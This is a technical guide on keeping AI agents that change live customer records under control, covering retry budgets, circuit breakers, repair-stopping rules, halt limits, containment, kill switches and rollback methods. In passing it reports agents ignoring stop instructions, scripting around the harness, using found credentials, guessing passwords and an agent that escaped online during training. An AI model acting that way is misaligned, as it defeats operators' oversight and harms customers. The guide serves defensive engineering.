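A retry budget is a limit shared by all layers of software, which keeps their retries from multiplying. In *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, Joshi (2026) proposes that the budget cover a whole failure episode, from the first failure until an answer arrives. The operator sets a maximum time and a maximum number of attempts, and the episode ends when either limit is reached. A single function should decide whether to retry, so that no other part of the harness can retry without it.

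Joshi's own harness shows how easy this is to get wrong. When the model's provider was overloaded, one layer made three attempts in each of six rounds, for a total of up to 18 requests. The screen showed a ten-minute limit, but the harness ran out of rounds after about 260 seconds. These requests went to the language model and changed nothing on a live system, but 18 attempts at an unprotected activation call could create 18 subscriptions.

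Where the harness counts attempts also matters. *Token Budgets* (2026) describes a test in which none of ten runs of the agent framework CrewAI finished, because the model sometimes produced malformed tool calls. The framework's internal retries ran out before its step counter took effect. A counter at the point where requests leave the harness would have included every attempt.

A budget can also cover all of a client's requests, as the 10% cap in the overload example does. A developer guide on skills.cat combines such a cap with a limit of fewer than three retries per request.

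#### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker stops calls to a service that keeps failing, including first attempts. Microsoft describes it as a proxy between the application and the service, with three states:

- Closed: calls go through, and the breaker counts recent failures. If there are too many within a set period, it opens.
- Open: the breaker returns an error at once, without contacting the service, and a timer runs.
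- Half-open: when the timer expires, the breaker lets a few calls through as a test. If they succeed, it closes, and if they fail, it opens again.

In sample settings from Coding Shuttle, a programming tutorial site, the breaker opens when half of the last 100 calls have failed, waits ten seconds, and then allows five test calls.

The breaker's advantage over a retry limit is that it combines failures across agents. If 50 agents each activate a few customers, each agent may encounter too few errors to detect an outage, but a shared breaker will detect it. The breaker should count a timeout as a failure, even though the request's outcome is unknown.

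The test calls in the half-open state are real, so the breaker may create duplicates if it resends activations that timed out earlier. It could instead test the service using calls with keys, or activations that no agent has attempted yet. Closing the breaker shows that the service works again, but not what happened to the customers whose calls timed out, so the agents should not resend those calls just because the breaker has closed.

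### When repairs do harm

After a failed check, an agent often changes its work instead of repeating it. It might rewrite a script or fill in the missing activation date by hand. Such repairs can break something that was right, especially if the check was wrong to fail it. Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a rule for when to stop, which they call VRR-Stop. It uses four error rates:

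- ρ₀, the chance that the check accepts a bad result
- ρ₁, the chance that the check rejects a good result
- α, the chance that a repair turns a bad result into a good one
- β, the chance that a repair turns a good result into a bad one

Let b be the probability that the current result is good. One more repair gains α if the result is bad and loses β if it is good, so the expected gain is

$$G = (1 - b)\,\alpha - b\,\beta$$

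This is positive only while b is below

$$b^* = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + \beta}$$

The quality of the check does not appear in b\*. It matters for estimating b, which the method updates with Bayes' rule after each round of checks. After a single rejection, for example, the new value is

$$b' = \frac{b\,\rho_1}{b\,\rho_1 + (1 - b)(1 - \rho_0)}$$

In an invented example, an agent's work is good 70% of the time, and the check accepts 10% of bad results and rejects 20% of good ones. After one failed check, the probability that the work is good falls to about 34%. If repairs fix 20% of bad results but damage 60% of good ones, then b\*, the probability below which a repair helps on average, is 25%. Because 34% is above that threshold, another repair would do more harm than good on average, even though the work is probably bad.

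VRR-Stop then accepts the current result, which would be a poor choice on a live system when that result is probably wrong. In that case, the same calculation is a reason to halt and report.

Wu and colleagues tested the method mostly on maths problems, with up to eight checks per round and at most five repairs. In the "stress" settings, they deliberately used a repair prompt that did not fit the task. VRR-Guard is a cautious fallback that keeps the earlier result unless a new one gets at least five more of the eight votes. The table gives the share of final answers that were correct.

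| Setting | No repair | Always five repairs | VRR-Stop | VRR-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B, favourable | 74.0% | 87.5% | 84.5% | 81.0% |
| Qwen 3B, stress | 70.0% | 11.6% | 72.2% | 74.2% |
| Llama 8B, stress | 80.3% | 5.7% | 22.3% | 79.3% |

In the Qwen stress setting, VRR-Stop did much better than five forced repairs, but its lead over no repair at all was not statistically significant. VRR-Stop is useful because it distinguishes harmful repairs from useful ones, and an agent that never repaired would lose 13.5 points in the favourable setting. Making that distinction takes preparation, including up to 300 labelled examples of work before and after a repair.

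The method failed with Llama because that check barely distinguished good answers from bad ones, which made the estimates of its error rates unreliable. Unlimited repairs can be unsafe even with a good check. With a much stronger check, five forced repairs still cut the share of correct answers from 72.7% to 9.7%.

Gao, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, found milder damage in code repair. When they forced coding agents to keep revising, 82.0% of programs were correct after one revision and 67.3% after two. By the second revision, the share that had been correct at some point had risen to 84.7%, so the agents were turning correct programs into wrong ones.

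Neither study involved a live system, and live systems differ in two important ways. VRR-Stop treats its eight checks as independent evidence, but eight readbacks from the same outdated search index are only one piece of evidence, and counting them separately would make the agent far too confident. A bad repair to a customer's record also takes effect immediately, so the agent can't simply discard it like a bad draft.

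### What to tell the agent about the failure

If the rule allows another attempt, the designer has to choose what the harness tells the model. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several messages on tasks where an agent gathers figures with tools and reports a total. For 55 runs that had ended in a wrong answer, the harness restored the conversation to the last step where the agent had gathered facts and let it continue from there.

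Retrying alone corrected 16% of the runs. Naming the failed check, without giving any values, corrected 45%. A general instruction to re-check corrected 36%. A message that gave the finding with its values also corrected 36%, even though 26 of those 55 messages contained the right total. These percentages are averages over three repeats.

After a correction for testing five messages, only the difference between naming the check and trying again remains significant. The gap between 45% and 36% may be chance, so the study doesn't show that values do harm. It does support returning "the activation date is missing" instead of "failed", which takes almost no work if the check already reports each part of its condition separately.

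Restoring the conversation was harmless in these tests because the tools were simulated. On a live system, restoring it to a point before the activation call would remove the model's only record of the call, and the model would probably send it again.

When the tool itself was broken, a retry returned the same broken result, so Dubey's system escalated those cases. In a test that trapped the agent in a loop, escalating ended all five runs at step 10, whereas they had previously continued to step 30.

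### Limits in current products

Several agent products have published limits of this kind. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier, a second program that reviews each tool call and blocks risky ones. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex. OpenHands, a platform for coding agents, checks the conversation for repetition. *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of personal agents, lists the step and time limits it used for several other agents, two of which are in the table.

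| Product | What triggers the limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, auto mode | 3 blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session | a person has to approve actions |
| Codex, Auto-review | 3 denials in a row, or 10 in the last 50 reviews | the turn ends |
| OpenHands | the same action with the same error 3 times, or with the same result 4 times | the detector reports the agent as stuck |
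| Hermes | 50 steps or 300 seconds | the run ends |
| nanobot | 30 steps or 300 seconds | the run ends |

None of these limits would prevent a second subscription, because the second activation call creates the duplicate and the lowest limit is three. The limits for Claude Code and Codex also count only actions that the reviewer refused, so an allowed call that times out doesn't count. All of these limits are useful as a last resort for ending a run that is making no progress, but the operator still needs a rule for the failed check.

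The products' instructions are closer to such a rule. After a denial, OpenAI's Codex sends the model an instruction not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The model may continue only with a materially safer alternative and should otherwise stop and ask. An instruction like this would also suit a failed check, because it covers an agent that tries something more drastic instead of retrying, as one did at PocketOS.

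A limit also has to stop the run, not just the call. OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection*, a feature for agents that repeat themselves, is off by default. When a developer turns it on, it can observe a repeated call, block it, switch to a stronger model for one turn, or stop the run. In a separate article, OpenRouter warns that with blocking alone, a model can keep requesting the blocked call forever unless another limit ends the run.

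### The case against halting too readily

Every halt leaves a customer waiting and takes up someone's time, so a rule that halts the agent at every doubt has drawbacks too. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give evidence on both halting too early and halting too late. They gave coding agents repair tasks and then broke the environment, such as by making the source files read-only. Some faults needed outside help, while others cleared after a retry or two. For each run, they marked the step at which the agent had seen enough to know that it needed help.

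On average, agents without a way to escalate had seen enough to stop after 7.5 steps, but then made another 39 tool calls. They used their whole 80-step budget in 34.0% of these runs. Adding a tool for escalating to a person, with instructions for using it, cut that share to 6.7%. The share of runs with an unsafe request, such as guessing a password, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%. All of the unsafe requests came after the agent had seen enough to stop.

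The rule made agents escalate needlessly in ten of about 1,600 runs with temporary faults. In those ten, the fault would have cleared after two failed calls. Nine of them came from one model, GPT-5.6 Terra, whose success rate on recoverable faults fell from 70.1% to 63.7%. The benefit looks much larger than the harm, but half of the twelve kinds of fault in the test were permanent barriers. Where most faults are brief, an operator would see more needless halts and fewer useful ones. Allowing two safe retries before the halt would have avoided all ten needless escalations.

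#### False alarms

Even a fairly accurate check produces mostly false alarms if real failures are rare. Dubey tested a statistical monitor that looks for unusual behaviour. It caught 54% of failures but also flagged 11 of 63 healthy runs. Suppose an operator has 1,000 runs a day and 20 of them fail. At those rates, the monitor would raise about 182 alarms, and only 11 would be real.

The exact checks caught 60% of failures and flagged none of the 63 healthy runs or the 64 in a later batch. With so few runs, the true rate could still be around 2%, which would mean about 20 false alarms a day, a workload a person can handle. Exact checks are therefore better suited to triggering a halt, and a statistical monitor to triggering another readback, which uses few resources.

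#### People who stop reading

Frequent halts also wear out the people who have to answer them. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission. That could mean that most commands are harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

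The testers had less to lose because they worked in a test environment rather than on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for a feature of its own product. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to either fact. It also weakens the case for Claude Code's own limit, because after three blocked actions the product returns to manual approval, which did worse in this test.

In the same report, users rejected 39% of the whole plans that Claude presented for approval. People seem to pay attention when questions are substantial and infrequent. An operator can reduce interruptions and make each one more substantial by letting the agent resolve read delays and safe retries by itself, and by combining the halts from one outage into a single report.

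#### Unfinished work

A blunt turn limit can also lose completed work. In the forum thread *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a developer describes agents that reached their turn limit and ended with an error. The developer could not retrieve the final output or the last tool result, although some of the work seemed to be done. Trying one more step produced the same error.

If this happened during the customer task, nobody would know whether the agent had sent the activation call, and the obvious response would be to rerun the whole task. The harness should therefore record each call before sending it and keep that record when a limit ends the run.

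The agent may also have nobody to ask. According to third-party documentation from Arantic, repeated blocks end the session in Claude Code's non-interactive mode because no user is present to approve anything. An operator who runs agents overnight could limit each halt to the affected customer, so the agent finishes the others and leaves that case open for the morning. This works if the failure concerns a single record. If the check fails for several customers in a row, the failures probably share a cause, and the agent should stop the whole batch.

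## Containing the agent and its unfinished work

Once the halting rule triggers, the harness stops passing the model's changes to the live system, but work the agent started earlier may continue. The activation call may be queued, a welcome message may be waiting to go out, and a second agent that the first one created may still be working on the same customer. The operator can contain this work or try to roll the system back.

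| | Containment | Rollback |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | What the agent and its unfinished work can still do | The records themselves |
| What the operator needs to know | Which agents, queues and logins could still produce a change | Which changes took effect, what the records contained before, and who has changed them since |
| Speed | Seconds or minutes, if the operator has prepared it | Minutes to days, because someone first has to find out what happened |
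| How it can fail | It misses a route, such as a forgotten scheduled job, or blocks other people's work | A late commit reverses it, it overwrites someone else's change, or the effect is permanent |

### Why containment normally comes first

Suppose the operator starts with a rollback. The activation call timed out at 30 seconds, and at 60 seconds the operator sets the customer to inactive. A readback at 70 seconds confirms the status, so the operator closes the case. At 90 seconds the service executes the original call, and the customer is active again with a subscription that nobody is checking for because the case is closed.

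An agent that is still running may also undo the rollback. It was told to activate the customer, and its next readback returns "inactive", just as it would if its call had never worked, so it may send the call again.

Containment also requires less information than a rollback. The operator can block the agent's writes without knowing whether the customer is active. If the block was unnecessary, the operator lifts it and has lost some time. A rollback based on a wrong guess adds a second error, such as locking out a customer who has paid.

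The operator should normally contain the agent before undoing its work, but should reverse that order when the chance to undo something is about to run out. Suppose the agent has sent the welcome message, with the customer's account details in it, to the wrong person, and the company's mail service holds each message for 60 seconds before delivery. If the operator first spends ten minutes tracking down other agents, a stranger receives the details and nobody can take them back. The operator should instead cancel the message at once, even without knowing whether it has already gone, because a late cancellation simply fails. The operator also needs a separate login for this, in case containment has already disabled the agent's.

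Other deadlines leave more time. Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, allows 48 hours to reverse a deletion. That is enough time to stop the agent before reversing the deletion, but not to investigate for a week first.

### The steps of containment

AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* describes an automatic response to an agent that behaves abnormally. A program saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, open sessions and pending operations. It then blocks all of the agent's permissions and finally notifies other workflows that depend on it.

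Taking the snapshot first protects the evidence, but the agent can keep acting during it. If the snapshot takes 30 seconds and the agent makes a change every two seconds, it makes 15 more changes. After a failed check, the harness can prevent those changes by refusing new writes and holding queued work before it takes the snapshot, since neither step destroys evidence.

#### Refuse new writes

The harness blocks every tool that can change something and leaves read-only tools available, so the agent can still take readbacks and write its report. It is safest to allow only the tools that the operator has listed as read-only, because a list of forbidden tools goes out of date as soon as someone adds a tool without updating the list. A shell or database console can both read and write, so the harness should block it unless it runs under a read-only login.

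The harness has to check for a halt just before sending each call, because a model can request several calls in one step. Suppose the model requests the activation and the welcome message together, and the harness runs them in order. If the harness checked only when the request came in, it would still send the message after the activation had timed out.

#### Hold queued work

Some of the agent's work may have left the harness but still be waiting in one of the company's own queues. The operator should hold these items rather than delete them, because deleting them loses both the work and the evidence. To hold only the affected customer's items, the operator needs a label on each one that identifies the customer and the agent's run. Without labels, the operator must either hold every customer's items or let the affected ones go out.

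A held call can outlast its idempotency key, so each held item needs a fresh check before its release.

#### Save logs and state

A harness may keep much of a run's record in memory, so ending its process can erase the list of calls it sent. A snapshot taken beforehand should include the conversation, every call with its time and reply, and the idempotency keys. It will probably also contain customer data and perhaps passwords, so it needs the same protection as the live system.

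AWS recommends evidence that does not depend on the agent's own logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies advise operators to deny agents write access to logs and to require a person's approval before any request to delete logs goes ahead. In one of their scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

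#### Stop subagents and scheduled jobs

An agent may start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of its task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that operators cannot always see subagents or long chains of delegation. The agent may also have scheduled a job, such as "in one hour, activate the customer if the status is still inactive", that would run after the agent had stopped.

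The harness can stop only the subagents and jobs it has on record, so it should record each one when the agent creates it. The agencies also recommend keeping a registry of trusted agents and denying access to any agent or key not listed in it. This would block an unrecorded subagent if it used its own identity rather than its parent's.

Workflows that depend on the agent should switch to a safe fallback when they receive the notification. The operator has to check what that fallback does. For example, if a billing program's fallback is to activate an inactive customer itself, the program can create the duplicate that the halt was supposed to prevent.

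#### Withdraw credentials

Many servers automatically restart a program that has stopped, so a stopped agent can start again with the same identity and permissions. AWS therefore lists stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials as a mistake. The remedy is to attach a policy to the agent's role, the identity it works under, that denies every action. The role remains for investigators to examine.

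Withdrawing an agent's access works best if each agent has its own identity. If five agents share a login, withdrawing it stops all five. Some systems check permissions only at startup and store the result, so a withdrawal has no effect until that result expires. Withdrawal also doesn't cover a token that the agent has found elsewhere, as happened at PocketOS.

Withdrawing the agent's credentials is usually excessive for a single activation that timed out, since the harness can block writes for that customer alone. Withdrawal makes sense when the agent is suspect, for instance because it has tried to get around the block. Withdrawal can also leave work half-finished. If the activation tool sets the status in one call and opens the subscription in a second, withdrawing credentials between the two leaves an active customer without a subscription.

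#### Account for requests already sent

Finally, the harness lists every write that has no confirmed outcome, with its time, target, content and key. An entry stays open until the evidence shows that the write took effect or that it never can. The operator can't treat the system as fully contained while any entry is open. In the running example the list has one entry, but it may have dozens if an outage interrupts an agent that is activating 40 customers.

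### Why ending the agent's process does not stop a late commit

Once the service has accepted a request, it has its own copy and no longer needs the program that sent it. The sequence might be as follows:

1. At 0 seconds, the harness sends the activation call.
2. At 1 second, the service checks the agent's login, accepts the call and puts it in a queue.
3. At 30 seconds, the harness stops waiting and returns a timeout error.
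4. At 40 seconds, the operator ends the agent's process.
5. At 45 seconds, the operator withdraws the agent's credentials.
6. At 90 seconds, the service takes the call from its queue and activates the customer.

The fourth step affects only the machine the agent runs on, and the call is on a different one. The fifth step helps only if the service rechecks the login just before it executes the call. Here it checked once, at 1 second, when the login was still valid. The operator can find out beforehand how a service behaves by trying this sequence with a test customer.

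Ending the process can even make the late commit harder to notice. A harness that keeps running with its writes blocked can still read the record, and would detect soon after 90 seconds that the customer had become active. If nothing is running, the change goes unnoticed until a person checks the record.

### Where to enforce the halt

An operator can enforce a halt in the model's instructions, in the harness, through the credentials or in the service itself. The table compares how each handles three kinds of call.

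| Place | New call by the agent | Call by a subagent on another machine | Call already in the service's queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's instructions | usually stopped | not stopped | not stopped |
| Harness | stopped, if every call goes through it | stopped only if the subagent uses the same harness | not stopped |
| Credentials | stopped, unless the agent has another login | stopped if it uses the same identity | stopped only if the service checks the login again |
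| Service | stopped | stopped | stopped, if the service checks for a halt before it executes the call |

#### The model's instructions

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its own models in September 2026. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model must fail a task rather than break a rule in the code, and must not resist correction or shutdown. The code also ranks the operator's policies above the user's preferences, so a user who wrote "just get this customer activated" could not override an operator's rule for halting.

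The Indian Express's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* adds that any violation of the code counts as a failure. If the operator's policies forbid writing "active" directly to the database, an agent that does so has presumably failed, even though the customer ends up active.

There is no evidence yet of how well this works, because Microsoft planned to collect public comments before training models on the code. Even a well-trained model can apply such a rule only if it recognises that an action would break one. Resending a timed-out call breaks no rule unless the operator has written one about it.

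Instructions to halt are also unreliable because models respond to obstacles differently. OpenAI reports that its earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, while a newer one often kept trying. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that agents may bypass system-level instructions to reach their objectives. Woo and colleagues found that in Llama models, even changing how the harness arranges the conversation can make an instruction to stop ineffective.

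#### The harness and the credentials

The harness applies the halt in ordinary code, so the result doesn't depend on how the model interprets an instruction. But an agent with a shell might bypass the halt by writing a script that contacts the activation service directly, since the harness would receive only a command to run a script. The operator can prevent this by letting the agent's machine reach the service only through the harness. The setting that switches the halt on should also be stored where the agent can't edit it.

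Withdrawing the agent's credentials also applies to scripts of this kind if they use the agent's login. The service or the permissions system enforces the withdrawal, so it works even if the harness has crashed or has a bug. It is less precise, because it normally blocks everything the agent does, not just its work on one customer.

#### The service

Only the service can reliably stop a call that is already in its queue. One method is a fencing token, a number that the service checks against the customer's record before it makes a change. Suppose the record contains the number 17, and the harness sends 17 with the activation call. To stop the call, the operator raises the number in the record to 18. When the service takes the call from its queue at 90 seconds, it refuses the call because the numbers differ.

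This also resolves the unknown outcome, because once the number is 18, the old call has either already taken effect or never will. A single up-to-date readback then shows whether it took effect. If the customer is still inactive, the RetryBench rule permits a new activation call. The service must compare the numbers and make all its changes in one indivisible step. Otherwise, the operator might raise the number after the comparison but before the service opens the subscription.

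A company can build this into its own services but not into a billing provider's. For a request still in the provider's queue, the operator may have to set a block in the harness, which takes effect immediately, and also call the provider's support staff.

### What published guidance asks for

AWS gives the most detailed public guidance. It advises operators to first measure each agent's normal behaviour, such as its call and error rates, and set alarms for deviations. When a deviation is serious enough, software should isolate the agent within minutes. AWS warns that a manual process may leave the agent running for hours. It also calls for a manual override and quarterly tests of the whole procedure.

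The guidance names AWS's own products for each step. It gives no measurements of how well the procedure works, so "within minutes" is a goal. It is also meant for agents that behave unusually. A single activation call that times out looks normal by these measures and would probably not trigger an alarm, so an operator still needs a separate rule for the failed check.

The joint guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies published in May 2026 covers more ground in less detail. Besides the default of stopping when a situation is uncertain, it recommends:

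- live monitoring, with a way to interrupt a task while it is running
- automatic limits on an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly
- constraints that the agent cannot override
- tested procedures for detecting, containing and recovering from a compromised agent.

The agencies also want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. They don't specify an order for the containment steps or a time limit. They recommend "rollback mechanisms" that return a system to known-good agent behaviour, which a reader could mistake for a way to repair customer records. Reinstalling an earlier version of the agent may prevent the next mistake, but it doesn't repair the customer's record.

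Australia's Digital Transformation Agency standard for agents in government calls for kill switches, rollback and secure decommissioning, so that an agency can quickly halt an agent, contain the harm and restore the last known safe state. Monitoring should also cover changes in an agent's constraints and authorisations, to allow a timely fallback. The standard lists the shutdown requirement under decommissioning, which usually comes at the end of a system's life, but an agent may need to be shut down as early as its first day.

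Restoring the last known safe state also requires care when a call is in flight. The customer's last confirmed state is "inactive". If the agent restored that state immediately, the call could reverse the rollback at 90 seconds, so the agent has to finish containment first.

### Testing the stop

Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that during an OpenAI training run in September 2026, an alarm came within minutes but the automatic stop did not fire. Stop software rarely runs, so a fault in it can go unnoticed for months. The link between the alarm and the stop can also break while each works on its own. A test should therefore start with the failed check and let everything after it happen automatically, because pressing the stop button by hand skips that link.

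For the customer task, a test could run on a copy of the system with a simulated service that holds each activation call for 90 seconds. The agent sends the call, receives the timeout, and fails its check. The tester then looks for the following:

- No write reaches the service after the halt, apart from the call already in flight.
- That call is on the harness's list of open requests.
- Subagents stop, and no scheduled job runs during the next day.
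- If the test includes a withdrawal of credentials, the service refuses a write that the tester sends with the agent's login.
- The agent stays stopped after the machine restarts.

Quarterly tests are enough to find a stop that is completely broken, but they say little about one that fails occasionally. If a stop has worked in all of n tests, the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is

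$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

After five years of quarterly tests without a failure, n is 20 and p is about 14%. With an automatic test every night for a year, p falls below 1%. The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble a real halt. This assumption is less accurate if the tests always use the same fault.

The operator can also design the stop so that the agent halts when it loses contact with its monitor. The harness has permission to make changes for only 30 seconds at a time, and the monitor has to keep renewing it. If the monitor crashes or the network between them fails, the agent can make new changes for at most another 30 seconds. However, a fault in the monitor stops every agent that depends on it, including those working properly.

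### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is one a system can stay in without harm while nobody acts on it. Machine designers often choose an action over the more obvious option of freezing everything. A crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows how such an action can go wrong.

A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the next lane, in the path of a driverless taxi owned by the General Motors subsidiary Cruise. The taxi could not stop in time and hit her too, then tried to pull over out of traffic, according to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*. California's Department of Motor Vehicles found that the taxi moved about 20 feet at 7 mph with the woman pinned underneath, and said this likely increased her injuries (Anchorage Daily News, 2023).

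Cruise designed its cars to pull over after a collision. In a recall filing with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the company said this manoeuvre was meant to minimise safety risks and other disruption. Pulling over is often sensible, since a car that stays in a traffic lane may cause another crash. The defect, in Cruise's description as quoted by NHTSA, was that the car might pull over when it should have remained stationary, for example after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in its path.

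Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars, and Fortune (2023) reports that the new software keeps them stationary in similar cases. Finding this defect required details of what happened after the impact, but NHTSA found that two of Cruise's reports on the crash had left them out.

At 7 mph, a car covers 20 feet in about two seconds. A remote operator would hardly have had time to understand the situation and intervene, so Cruise's designers had to choose the safe state in advance. Pulling over was safe only if nobody was under the car. Staying stopped doesn't depend on that, though it would be a bad choice on a railway crossing.

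For the customer activation, it is usually safe to leave the record alone. If the service never executed the call, the customer has to wait. If it did, or still will, the customer has an account but no welcome message. Both are minor problems that a person can fix in the morning. Setting the customer to inactive could lock out someone who has paid, and a late commit could reverse the change anyway. But if the company charges for all open subscriptions at midnight, for example, the record is only safe to leave until then.

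Halting without making further changes is dangerous when the agent has temporarily removed a protection. If it switches off the company's fraud filter to import a batch of customers, then halts because a check fails halfway through, the filter stays off until someone switches it back on. The operator should therefore set up the harness in advance to take one closing action, switching the filter back on, without involving the model. This action is safe to repeat and doesn't depend on how many customers the agent has imported. Better still, the service could switch the filter back on automatically after ten minutes, which would work even if the harness had crashed.

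## Undoing what the agent has done

Containing the agent does not undo its earlier changes, and some of them may be wrong. Suppose the agent mixed up two customer numbers and activated the wrong customer. That customer's record is now marked active, the billing provider has charged the first month, and a welcome message has gone out.

The status is a field in the company's own database, so the operator can reset it. The provider can refund the charge, though the payment and the refund will both appear on the customer's bank statement. The message is already in the customer's inbox, so nobody can unsend it.

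An operator can undo changes by restoring an earlier copy of the data, cancelling a group of changes before they become final, or offsetting each change with a new one.

### Restoring a snapshot

A snapshot is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Restoring one takes several steps:

1. The operator saves a copy of the database before the agent starts.
2. When a check fails, the operator blocks everyone's writes, so that nobody adds records that the restore would wipe out.
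3. The operator replaces the current data with the copy.
4. Someone re-enters the good changes made since the copy.

The last step often takes the most work. If the copy dates from 9:00 and the restore happens at 9:40, correcting one wrong status may also erase 300 correct changes that other customers made in between. Restoring only the affected record avoids this, but that record may then no longer match others that refer to it, such as the subscription.

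A restore can also remove the protections against a late commit. If the service stores its idempotency keys in the same database, the keys from the last 40 minutes disappear, and the service treats an old call that arrives afterwards as new. A restore can reset a fencing token too. If the operator raised the token in the customer's record from 17 to 18 to block a queued call, the snapshot still contains 17, so the queued call becomes valid again. The operator has to raise the token again before letting the service run.

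A copy's omissions are also easy to overlook. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cordon* with five scripted failures in a folder of files, comparing their own system, Cordon, with methods that use Git. After each undo, a program checked whether the work could continue.

| Method | Median differences left behind | Work could continue | Median time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 0 | 15 of 15 trials | 4 ms |
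| Git restore | 73 | 0 of 15 | 11 ms |
| Git reset | 73 | 0 of 15 | 12 ms |
| Git reset and clean | 0 | 12 of 15 | 22 ms |

Git restores only the files it tracks, so files the agent had created remained. Adding the "clean" command removed most of them, but one failure had changed a file's permissions, which ordinary Git commands did not restore. An operator who compared only file contents would have missed the permission change.

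### Reversing a transaction before it is final

A transaction is a group of changes that takes effect completely or not at all. For the activation, it could work like this:

1. The service opens a transaction in its database.
2. It sets the status, fills in the activation date and adds the subscription. Everyone else still sees the old record.
3. It checks the result.
4. If the check passes, the service commits, which makes all the changes final together. If the check fails or the service crashes, the database discards them all.

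Discarding uncommitted changes does no harm because nobody has acted on them yet. It would also prevent the half-finished activations described earlier. But an ordinary transaction covers only one database, and its changes can't be discarded after the commit. An open transaction may also lock the records it uses. A conventional program holds such a lock for a few milliseconds, but an agent may hold it much longer if it calls its model during the transaction.

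Several recent tools extend the idea to everything an agent does in a task. Cordon lets the agent work on a shadow copy of its files and puts outgoing actions, such as messages, in an outbox. It checks the changes and the outbox together before anything becomes final. Cordon stopped the harmful effect in all 45 risky workflows that Chen, Dong and colleagues built, while methods modelled on existing defences stopped it in 14. The team designed the workflows around risks that appear only across several steps, which favours a tool that checks whole tasks. When the test automatically approved every risky action, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26.

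A shadow copy doesn't help with an outside service that executes each call at once. Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026), in *Atomix*, therefore sort actions by whether someone can undo them and whether they can wait:

- **Reversible.** Atomix runs the action immediately and reverses it if the task fails. A hotel reservation is an example, though cancelling may cost a fee.
- **Bufferable.** Atomix holds back an action such as writing a local file, and carries it out when the task commits.
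- **Irreversible.** Atomix holds back an email or a bank transfer and tells the agent that it is in a queue. The action goes out only on commit.

In the customer task, the activation can be undone, but the welcome message can't. Suppose the agent activates customer 4127 instead of 4172. The readback of 4172 fails, so the task aborts and the message is never sent. Atomix then reverses the calls the agent actually made, including the one for 4127, even if nobody has noticed the mix-up.

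This works only if the check runs before the commit. If the company discovers the mistake a day later, the message has already gone out. The tools, like a halt in the harness, also cover only calls that pass through them.

### Compensation

When a change is already final, the remaining option is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one. Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem developed this approach for databases in 1987 and called it a "saga". A saga splits a long task into steps, each of which becomes final on its own and has a matching compensation. If a step fails, the compensations for the completed steps run in reverse order (summarised in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model*, 2026).

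| Step | Compensation |
|---|---|
| 1. Create the customer record | Close the record |
| 2. Activate the customer and open a subscription | Cancel the subscription, refund the charge and set the status to inactive |
| 3. Send the welcome message | Send a correction |

The order matters because later steps depend on earlier ones. If the operator closed the record first, the subscription would belong to a closed record, and the operator might be unable to issue the refund.

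Compensation does not erase every effect of the original action. The customer has seen the charge, and another program may have read the active status and mailed a welcome pack. A correction also gives the customer a second message to read. The best protection is therefore to put the irreversible step last. The customer task already does this, so an agent that halts after a failed activation check hasn't sent anything it can't take back.

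A compensation can fail in the same ways as the original action. A refund may time out, and repeating it without an idempotency key might refund the customer twice. If the outcome of the original charge is unknown, the provider may refuse the refund because there is no charge yet, and then charge the customer a minute later. So the operator needs to find out first whether the original charge went through, or at least make sure it no longer can.

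The table compares the ways of undoing the mistaken activation.

| Effect | Restore a snapshot | Abort before commit | Compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status set to active | resets it | nobody ever sees it | resets it, but others may have acted on it |
| Charge at the billing provider | no effect | prevents it, if the charge can wait | refunds it |
| Welcome message | no effect | prevents it | can only add a correction |
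| Other customers' later changes | deletes them | no effect | no effect |

### How well these methods work for agents

Mohammadi and colleagues compared several methods by counting how many emails went out that should not have. In 500 trials, an agent's task failed for one of five reasons, such as a broken tool or the agent switching to another plan.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
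| No transaction | 500 |
| Saga with compensation | 400 |
| Returning to a checkpoint and replaying | 200 |
| Atomix | 0 |
| Atomix, with the email tool labelled wrongly | 300 |

The saga did badly because it acts after the email has been sent. Replaying from a checkpoint sent emails because it repeated failed calls. Two older methods that also hold back the email did as well as Atomix but needed more code for each tool. Every method delivered all 500 valid emails, so Atomix did not get its score of zero by blocking every email.

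The last row matters most to an operator. Someone has to label each tool as reversible or irreversible, and one wrong label allowed most of the invalid emails to be sent.

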